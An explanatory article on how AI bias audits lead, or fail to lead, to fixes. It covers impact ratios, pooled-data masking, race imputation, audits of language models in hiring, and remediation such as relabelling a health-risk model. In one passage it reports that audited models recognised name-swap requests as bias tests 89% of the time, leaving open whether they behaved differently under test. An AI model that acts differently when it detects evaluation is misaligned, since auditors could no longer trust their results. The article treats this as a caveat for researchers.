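# How audit findings of bias lead to fixes in deployed AI systems

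## What are a bias audit and a remediation, and what lies between them?

A bias audit is a structured test of whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. For example, it might test whether a hiring tool puts forward fewer women than men, or whether a face-matching system misidentifies Black people more often than white people. Remediation is any change made because of the audit's findings. It may involve changing the model, its data, its settings or how an organisation uses it, and it may also include redress for people the system has already harmed.

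Systems that score or rank people are now common. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that many American workers apply for jobs through AI screeners, which can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

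A bias audit does not change the system it examines. If an auditor finds that a screening tool passes over women, the tool will keep sorting applications the same way until someone changes it, and the law may not require anyone to do so. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit and a public summary of the results, but *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the city does not require employers to correct the problems an audit finds.

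Only someone with authority over the tool can change it, and two organisations often share that authority. The vendor supplies the system and controls the model. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people, usually sets the cut-off score and decides what happens to those who fall below it. An audit report can reach either organisation or neither.

### Who audits, and on what terms

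*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. Auditors can work for the company that built the system and still count as independent, as long as they are separate from the engineers who built it. Asking who pays for the audit, what the auditors can see, and who decides whether to publish the results is more informative than asking whether the audit is independent.

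In an internal audit, the organisation that builds or runs the system pays, and its own staff do the work. They usually have what researchers call white-box access, meaning they can see the code, the training data and the inside of the model. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, observes that such teams are also well placed to get problems fixed. But companies do not typically disclose the results, and outsiders can seldom learn whether anyone carried out the recommendations. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that the public does not regard internal audits as credible.

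In a commissioned audit, outsiders examine an organisation that pays for the work and agrees its scope. The auditors usually get only partial access, through documents, evaluation protocols and tests under controlled conditions. Whether the results are published depends on the contract. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two audits of hiring vendors that differed in this respect. Contractors for pymetrics examined the company's code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published their method and results in full. Researchers still objected when pymetrics marketed the work as a third-party audit, because the company had funded it and several of its employees were co-authors. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, and critics faulted HireVue for misrepresenting the results and putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

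Some of these conflicts of interest have plausible remedies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns safety and security audits of the leading AI developers, proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between industry and auditing. These measures would make findings easier to trust, but they would not give auditors any power over the system.

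Independent external auditors, mostly journalists, academics and civil society groups, have no contract with the organisation they examine. They find their own funding, choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they generally have only black-box access, meaning they can feed inputs to the system and observe its outputs. Birhane and colleagues note that these auditors struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation, and that they face corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods after publication.

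The labels vary between writers and between laws. Birhane and colleagues count every hired auditor as internal because a contract exists, including the "independent auditors" of the European Union's Digital Services Act. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements the city's hiring law, disqualifies as an independent auditor anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for or has a financial stake in the employer or vendor. But in the rule's own example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit and the vendor gives the auditor the data, so a company that advertises an "independent audit" may well mean a commissioned one.

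### What the auditor measures

The simplest measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 600 from group A and 450 from group B. The selection rates are 60% and 45%. Dividing a group's rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio:

impact ratio for group B = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

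Under the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC (1978) set out in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher ratio that way. Group B's ratio is below 0.8. It would have been exactly 0.8 if the tool had passed 30 more of the group's members, 480 in all. The employer could also reach 0.8 by passing only 562 people from group A and nobody extra from group B. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain for the other, is called levelling down, and it raises the impact ratio just as passing more people from group B would.

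The guidelines allow exceptions to the rule. A large gap may mean little when the numbers are small, and a smaller gap may still count when it is both statistically and practically significant. If 12 of 20 applicants from one group are selected and 9 of 20 from another, the ratio is also 0.75, but chance alone would often produce a gap like that. If 600 of 1,000 are selected from one group and 500 of 1,000 from the other, the ratio is 0.83, which passes, but a gap of ten percentage points among 2,000 applicants is very unlikely to arise by chance.

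The worked tables in New York's rule include an example of how ratios for small groups can be unreliable. The ratio for women against men is 0.979, and no racial group falls below 0.84. When the auditor splits the applicants by both sex and race, the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, below the 0.8 threshold. But the tool selected seven of only 17 women in this group, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. The rule also lets an auditor exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data from the ratio calculation, with a stated justification, and these 17 women are well under 2%.

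For tools that give scores and leave the selection to people, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection instead uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In its example of a "culture fit" score, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.82.

The legal basis for the four-fifths rule has weakened in 2026. The rule is part of disparate-impact law, which covers practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group. In June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.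 National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. The EEOC's agenda, which National Law Review summarised in July, projected final action in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. None of this changes the calculation itself, which New York's rule still requires.

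Selection rates show how often each group gets the favourable outcome, but not whether the system's decisions were correct. To check that, an auditor needs to know what actually happened, and the usual measure is the false positive rate: of the people the system should not have flagged, the share it did flag. Suppose software predicts reoffending, and 1,000 people in each of two groups never reoffend. If the software flags 200 of them in one group and 400 in the other, the false positive rates are 20% and 40%.

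Another standard is calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to. For example, if 60% of the people in one group who score seven out of ten go on to reoffend, 60% of those who score seven in the other group should too. The best-known dispute in the field was over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and the developer replied that its scores were calibrated. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show that auditors who start from the same data can reach opposite verdicts, since a system can satisfy one definition of fairness while failing another.

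### Kinds of remediation

The weakest response to a finding is a public statement. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which studied reactions to entries in a public database of AI incidents, uses a definition of a response that requires only a direct acknowledgement of the incident. Explaining what happened and what the organisation is doing about it is optional. A statement does not change the system, so it counts as remediation only in the loosest sense. In many of the 1,060 incidents that Xiao and colleagues classified, a statement was the only response the public saw.

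The next kind of fix changes a system's settings or how its output is used. Most scoring systems have a decision threshold, the score above which they flag, match or recommend a person, and a deployer can move it without building a new model. A deployer can also keep the score but change how it is used, for example by sending low-scoring applications to a recruiter instead of having the software reject them outright. This is quick and inexpensive, but also easy to fake. Xiao and colleagues report the criticism that employers can add a human reviewer to look accountable without real reform.

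Correcting or retraining the model is a deeper fix because it changes how the system scores people. Revising the data goes back further, to the examples the model learned from. LinkedIn did something of both when it reworked a name-prediction algorithm, using a more diverse set of names, to reduce gender bias. These repairs take time that the operators of a live system may not have, and Vadlamani and colleagues say that the deadlines for correcting a deployed model rule out full retraining.

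Withdrawal removes the disparity by removing the system. FaceApp, a photo-editing app, dropped its "hot" filter after users complained that it reinforced racist and Eurocentric standards of beauty. Compensation is at the top of the scale because it is the only response in Xiao and colleagues' catalogue that gives something material to the people harmed.

This rough order reflects how much an organisation gives up and how far into the system the change reaches, not how well the change works. A company can compensate past applicants and still leave the biased model running. A well-chosen threshold may help future applicants more than a careless retraining would.

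### Six steps from a finding to a lasting fix

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: discovering which harm to look for, setting the standard, measuring performance, and communicating the results. The auditor's work ends there, but most of what decides whether anything improves happens afterward. A finding can lead to a fix through publicity, internal review, a legal mandate, a lawsuit, or pressure on a public agency. The fair way to compare these routes is to count how many of the following steps a finding completes under each.

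1. Somebody detects the disparity. This takes access to the system and data on who belongs to which group. In New York's worked example, 250 applicants whose sex or race nobody recorded fall outside every calculation.

2. The organisation accepts the finding. The developer of COMPAS did not, and it had a respectable statistical argument for refusing. Acceptance comes more easily when both sides have settled on a measure beforehand.

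3. The finding reaches someone with authority over the system. A deployer who learns that a model is biased can move the threshold or cancel the contract, but only the vendor can retrain the model. Inside a large company, the audit team and the people who decide on releases may sit far apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* would have full, unredacted reports go to boards and executives, even where the public sees only a summary.

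4. That person changes something, and does more than issue a statement.

5. An auditor measures again. Until this re-audit, a fix is an announcement. Suppose the vendor in the example above retrains its tool, and the next 1,000 applicants from each group yield 580 and 500 selections. The impact ratio has risen from 0.75 to 0.86, which looks like success, but perhaps a different sort of applicant turned up the second time. Running the old and new versions on the same applications would settle it.

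6. The change lasts. A model that passes its re-audit in March can drift by September, because the people it scores have changed or because users have adapted to its outputs, and for this reason Vadlamani and colleagues argue for continuous monitoring. New York's rule goes some way towards this by barring the use of a tool whose latest audit is more than a year old. Even withdrawal can come undone: Xiao and colleagues found that companies are under no obligation to keep a discontinued feature switched off, and that similar functions sometimes reappear in modified form.

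## What can audits detect, and what do they miss?

What an audit can detect depends mainly on how much access the auditors have to the system. External auditors usually have only black-box access, and most of their methods try to learn more from that access.

### Testing from outside

The simplest way to audit a system is to give it two inputs that differ in only one trait and compare the outputs. Economists first used this method on human employers, sending them fictitious job applications under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied it to 14 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They then asked each model whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen.

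Each model judged 24,024 pairs. The oldest, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both candidates the same answer in most of them. In 953 pairs it advanced only the white-named candidate, and in 443 it advanced only the Black-named one, so the gap in callback rates is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions would divide about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a division this lopsided. Since the profiles match in everything else, the names must have caused the gap. But names signal social class as well as race, as Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) confirmed when they checked the names used in *AgentFairBench*. A paired test also can't show how a system treats real applicants, who differ in more than their names. For example, a tool that ignores names may still reject more women because it marks down career breaks.

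Auditors can also run the system on a benchmark, a set of examples for which they already know the right answers and each person's group. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis products, used this method. A benchmark gives error rates for each group, but only for people and conditions like those in the set. For example, good results on well-lit portraits are weak evidence that a system will work well on blurry security footage.

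On online platforms, auditors can create fake accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what the platform shows each one. These accounts have no real history, so the platform may treat them differently from real users' accounts. Researchers used a variant of this method to test Meta's ad delivery. They bought pairs of similar job ads and compared the audiences Meta chose for them.

Finally, auditors can gather reports from users, who notice problems that no auditor thought to test for. These reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because people who notice nothing don't write in, and a rejected applicant rarely learns how the system treated anyone else. Auditors also have few tools for this work. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) sorted 390 audit tools by purpose and found only 45 for discovering harms, a category that includes hotlines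 and incident databases.

Users also overlook some biases. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 500 US adults pairs of cases. In each case, a language model had made different choices depending on the demographic group of the character it was playing. Participants picked the case in each pair that they thought deserved review more. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, and some accepted stereotypes that matched their own expectations. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this portrayed women as fearful, while another found it realistic.

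### What more access can reveal

Besides the model and its training data, internal auditors can often examine the system's logs and what later happened to the people it judged. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, methods and internal evaluations. Each kind of access helps with different causes of bias:

| What the auditor can see | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
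|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Whether results differ between groups, or change with a name | Why they differ |
| Logs of real decisions | The stage or decision threshold at which a group loses out | Whether the decisions were correct |
| Real outcomes | Unequal false positive rates and poor calibration | What produced the errors |
| Training data | Groups with too few examples; past discrimination in the labels | How far the model relies on the flawed data |
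| Model internals | Variables that stand in for race or sex | What staff do with the scores |
| Documents and working practices | Biased search filters, unwritten rules, human discretion | How large the resulting gap is |

Organisations that do share data with outsiders often share a reduced version, to protect privacy or trade secrets. Zaccour and colleagues tested how much the data can be reduced before an audit becomes unreliable. They trained one model to predict reoffending, using records of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict public health coverage, using records of 221,702 people in New York State. They measured each model's racial gap with good data, then repeated the audit with worse data.

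Auditors who received only a table of correct and incorrect predictions for each group could still measure the gap between groups accurately if the sample was large, even after the researchers added random noise for privacy. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used similar tables in 2021 to compare how a childcare-allowance fraud algorithm treated men and women. Because these tables contain only totals, auditors can't use them to look for the cause of a gap.

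Audits that use individual records can be wrong when the sample is small or the records are incomplete. In one test with a true gap of seven percentage points, a quarter of samples of 500 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged, as did more than a tenth of samples of 1,000. Querying a model with incomplete records can also distort the results. In the health data, removing two or three minor variables made the estimates unreliable, and when the true gap was large, missing variables made it look smaller.

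The worst results came from synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones. Synthetic records understated every real gap, and those from a generator called PrivBayes made both small and large gaps look like equal treatment. Some companies and auditing groups already promote synthetic data for audits.

If the organisation won't share the model's predictions at all, auditors who know how it built the model can train a copy and audit the copy. This worked in the simulations, but in the reoffending case the auditors needed a sample about 160% larger to get reliable results. The method also depends on accurate information about the original model.

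Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can look cooperative by releasing poor data that hides its disparities. It can also show auditors a system that differs from the one users get.

### How pooled figures hide a gap

Complete data can still mislead an auditor who adds it up in the wrong way. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs, and 100 people from group X and 100 from group Y apply for each:

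| | X selected | Y selected | Y's rate ÷ X's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 1.40 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 95 of 200 | 0.95 |

The pooled ratio of 0.95 easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the tool fails it in both jobs. In job A, it selects Y applicants at half the rate of X applicants, and in job B, it selects X applicants at only 0.71 times the rate of Y applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that can look fair on average while often recommending Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs.

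In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that pooling data hid disparities at pymetrics, the hiring vendor whose commissioned audit was disputed. Applicants to pymetrics play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model compares their play with that of at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role, and either recommends them or doesn't. The researchers obtained 4,197,168 applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper and start fixing problems before negative findings were published, but it couldn't veto the research.

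The researchers counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap had to be statistically significant, with a z-score of at least 1.96:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

s₁ is the highest selection rate of any group, s₂ is the rate of the group compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in those two groups, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. In job A, z is 3.65, so the job meets both conditions. The earlier example of 12 of 20 people against 9 of 20 meets only the first, because its z is 0.95.

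Taken as a whole, pymetrics passed. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, and the aggregate impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.839. (Dividing the two overall rates gives 0.90. The study's figure is lower because it averages across positions.)

The researchers then tested positions one by one, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. That left 772 positions for Black applicants, and 136 of them, or 17.6%, showed adverse impact. Among hundreds of tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction that aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged. After the correction, 82 positions, or 10.6%, still showed adverse impact. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15%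 of applications. If Black and Asian applicants to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

Earlier checks that looked reassuring could not show how the models performed across hundreds of live positions. The company's own researchers had published only pooled results, and the commissioned audit had inspected seven models and found that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and they note that the official example for New York City's audit law appears to merge data from several employers.

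In the study, 59.8% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect they undercounted the harm, because they could not count affected people who left the question blank or test positions with too few answers. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race differ from those who don't. The researchers also lacked data on how good the applicants were and could not see how pymetrics developed its models. They therefore couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well, which bears on whether a practice is lawful.

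Data from many employers also showed a pattern that an audit of a single employer would miss. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent.

### Where in the process a gap arises

An auditor who looks only at the end of a hiring process can miss gaps that open earlier. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public agency that matches job seekers with employers. The agency's analysts turn each vacancy into search terms, run them through the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. The audit covered seven stages, from a vacancy's arrival to the employer's decision, and about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022.

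Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by type, women were less likely than men to be shortlisted for mid-salary and full-time jobs. For mid-salary jobs, 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.786. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.758. Women had no such disadvantage for low-paid and part-time jobs, which offered less money or security. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

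The final hiring figure may be unreliable, because the agency doesn't systematically record what employers do after they receive a shortlist. The audit also couldn't establish what caused the gaps in the shortlists. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they used those filters. The vendor didn't tell the agency or the auditors how its matching works. The data also lacked candidates' skills and work experience, so differences in qualifications could account for part of the gaps. An agency that wanted to close them would not know from this audit whether to retrain its analysts, change the search settings or replace the platform.

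Some of the audit's most striking figures are based on few people. The shortlisting rate was 3.51% for non-binary candidates and 11.89% for men, but the data included only 285 non-binary candidates, ten of whom reached the shortlist. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that big, but its true size is very uncertain, and Galdón-Clavell treats the result as indicative. Gender was missing from 24% of all records. Auditors generally face a trade-off, because splitting the data by job, age or sex guards against masking but leaves fewer people in each comparison.

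An audit's findings also depend on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. The overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, which may explain some of the narrowing. If the agency had announced a fix in 2018, anyone comparing the gap before and after would probably have credited the fix with the narrowing.

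### When nobody recorded race

Many organisations don't record race, and some face legal restrictions on asking. US auditors often estimate it instead with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, published an assessment of the method in 2014 and used it in its fair-lending work.

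BISG starts with census figures on the race of people who share a surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) sets out the calculation. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to race r is proportional to

P(r | s) × P(g | r)

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to race r, and the second is the share of all people of race r who live in that area. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname are white and 30% are Black, and the area is home to 1 in every 100,000 white people in the country and 6 in every 100,000 Black people. Multiplying the two terms for each race gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.7 to 1.8, so BISG estimates a probability of 1.8 / 2.5, or 72%, that a person with that surname living in that area is Black. The calculation assumes that surname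 and area are unrelated among people of the same race.

*STRATA* (2025) reports that the method's overall accuracy is often a little over 80%. Errors on that scale can hide a disparity. Suppose an employer selects 60% of 1,000 applicants from group X and 40% of 1,000 from group Y, an impact ratio of 0.67. If the method misclassifies a random 200 people from each group as members of the other, the apparent selection rates become 56% and 44%, and the ratio rises to 0.79, just short of passing. *ℓBISG* (2026) proves that assigning each person to a single race always shrinks the gap like this if names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race and area.

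When auditors don't know people's race, they can estimate the probability that each person belongs to a group and assign those above a threshold to it. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that this method overstated the racial gap in a set of mortgage data, and that the error depended on the threshold. Auditors can avoid assignment by counting a person as, say, 72% Black and 28% white, but *Principled Frequentist Estimation* reports that this tends to understate gaps when errors in the estimated race are correlated with the outcome.

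BISG also misclassifies some women who take the surname of a husband of another race, because it estimates race partly from surname. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that these errors don't average out, even in a larger sample, if these women differ from other women of their race in the outcome under study. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes that it is generally impossible to determine the size of a disparity from such race estimates alone. A BISG-based audit can still give an organisation good reason to collect data on people's actual race, but a small improvement in a BISG-based re-audit is weak evidence that a fix worked.

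### Auditing language models and agents

Outsiders have often audited public language models because anyone can query them, but the results are contradictory. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists audits in which models favoured women and ethnic minorities and others in which they did the opposite, including conflicting findings about the same model, GPT-3.5.

An audit of one model version is poor evidence about the next, even when the vendor hasn't announced any fix. In the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names, while the 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by as much as 3.01 percentage points.

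The bias an audit finds may also depend on the task. Lukk gave 14 models requests for financial help from people with different names. When the models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favoured minority claimants, but when they ranked requests side by side, they penalised some minority groups. Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the average racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different situations, so that no single prompt looked like a bias test, the gap was $121.

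Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models and planned 36 comparisons between groups, none of which was significant after correction for multiple tests. Their hiring data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported, but they had too little data to rule one out for lending or triage. When they reran Lukk's materials, the results pointed in the same directions as the originals but were not significant. The reversal may be specific to charity appeals or to the way Lukk wrote them, and so far there is little reason to expect it in hiring.

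Their audit also showed how much the test itself can affect the result. Candidates at the top of a list gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, comparable to or larger than any demographic effect. When the applications differed only in names, the models ranked every candidate equal. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties alone don't show fairness. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models identified it as a bias test 89% of the time. We can't tell from the study whether they tied the candidates because they recognised a test or because the applications were otherwise the same. Either way, this format can't show how the models would choose between candidates who really differ.

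The wording of a job ad can affect an audit's results more than the wording of the auditor's instructions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-white candidates when an ad used inclusive language and disadvantaged them when it used coded language about cultural fit. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded only their instructions and found no effect. An employer that relies on an audit should therefore check that the auditor used the employer's own job ads.

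Auditors also have to separate bias from noise, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Morla and colleagues got this wrong in an early draft. They compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the average spread of six random numbers is about 2.25 times the average difference between two, so nearly all of the apparent bias came from comparing six scores with two. After they corrected the comparison, the consistent differences that remained were small and confined to hiring, where names suggesting white men scored lowest.

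Agents are harder to audit. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps, such as finding a clinic, comparing appointments and booking one. *AgentFairBench* tests decisions with prompts that imitate parts of this process, but each test is a single call to a model, and the model never uses a tool.

Alexander and colleagues studied a much wider range of everyday decisions. They drew activities from a US survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views. They found 506 situations in which its choices differed significantly between groups. For example, non-binary characters tended to choose the more private option, such as waiting for an enclosed service window instead of using an open desk. When the researchers reran 306 of these situations on two other models, the groups' choices mostly fell in the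 same order in more than 92% of them. The researchers were looking for gaps and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed none, so the total of 506 doesn't measure how common such bias is. The character's group was also specified, whereas a real agent may have to infer its user's group.

Small biases could add up when an agent makes many decisions for the same person. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that assumes a Native American user prefers informal contact. It might phone a clinic instead of booking online, and text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, leaving the user with fewer records to support a later complaint. Each choice would look harmless to an auditor who tested it alone, and none of these audits followed an agent through a series of decisions.

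## How is a deployed model corrected after an audit?

An audit can show that a gap between groups exists without showing its cause, and the right correction depends on the cause. Suppose a hospital's software overlooks Black patients who need extra care. The model may be predicting the wrong outcome, or it may rank patients well while the hospital sets the wrong cut-off for extra care. It may also make more mistakes about one group, or have learned a prejudice from its training text. If only the cut-off is wrong, the hospital can change it without paying for a new model, but a new cut-off does little to correct a model that predicts the wrong outcome.

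### Changing what the model predicts

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to pick patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product made by the health-care company Optum. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records and insurance claims.

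The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker on average to get the same score. The model did not use race as an input.

The bias came from the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. Optum's model predicted a patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration against costs would have passed the model. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black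 patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps depend on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, information that isn't available when a model makes a prediction.

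A more realistic estimate comes from three new models that the researchers trained on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They tested the models on the third of the data that they had held back:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top-scoring patients | Share of all costs these patients incurred | Share of all active chronic conditions they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
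| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. But the selected patients accounted for less of the total spending, which is a drawback for a health system that runs the programme mainly to save money.

Human review made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. Doctors saw the scores and helped decide who joined, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band, 26.9%.

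After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted Optum, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted costs, and kept the rest of the model as it was. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions:

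(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 84%

Optum publicly said it appreciated the work but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 *Nature* news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

The 84% reduction was measured on an experimental version of the algorithm. In 2019 the researchers hoped to see the improvements in a future release. In February 2024, Obermeyer told a Senate Finance Committee hearing that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the rebuilt algorithm or the original, and that none of the companies with cost-predicting tools had publicly disavowed them (*Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, 2026). In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), he stated that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". Optum may have changed the label without announcing it, but more than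 four years after the successful test, Obermeyer, who helped build the fix, could not tell whether any patient had benefited from it.

Leaving race out of a model does not prevent this kind of bias. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (2023) reports that the US Veterans Health Administration found racial bias in two of its own predictive models, STORM and CAN, although neither uses race, and that its teams were still revising them. Checking for a bad label doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the choice between costs and chronic conditions as the label, using a method called AEquity, and could identify the fairer one from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available records.

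### Moving the decision threshold

Sometimes the model ranks the people within each group sensibly, and the trouble lies in where the deployer sets the decision threshold. Suppose a tool scores patients from 0 to 10 for a certain illness, and a clinic follows up everyone at or above the threshold. Groups X and Y each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. Here are four ways to set the threshold:

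| Threshold | Ill patients missed in X | Ill patients missed in Y | Healthy patients flagged in X | Healthy patients flagged in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for everyone | 20 | 40 | 90 | 72 |
| 5 for everyone | 10 | 20 | 180 | 144 |
| 7 for X, 5 for Y | 20 | 20 | 90 | 144 |
| 8 for X, 7 for Y | 40 | 40 | 45 | 72 |

With a threshold of 7 for everyone, the clinic misses twice as many ill patients in Y as in X. Lowering the threshold to 5 for everyone halves the missed cases in both groups but doubles the false positives from 162 to 324, and the clinic still misses twice as many ill patients in Y as in X.

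Lowering the threshold for Y alone equalises the share of ill patients missed in each group, but raises Y's false positive rate to 16%, widening the gap with X's 10%. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) gives the standard terms. Equal opportunity requires the tool to catch the same share of ill patients in each group, while equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. Separate thresholds achieve equal opportunity here but not equalized odds.

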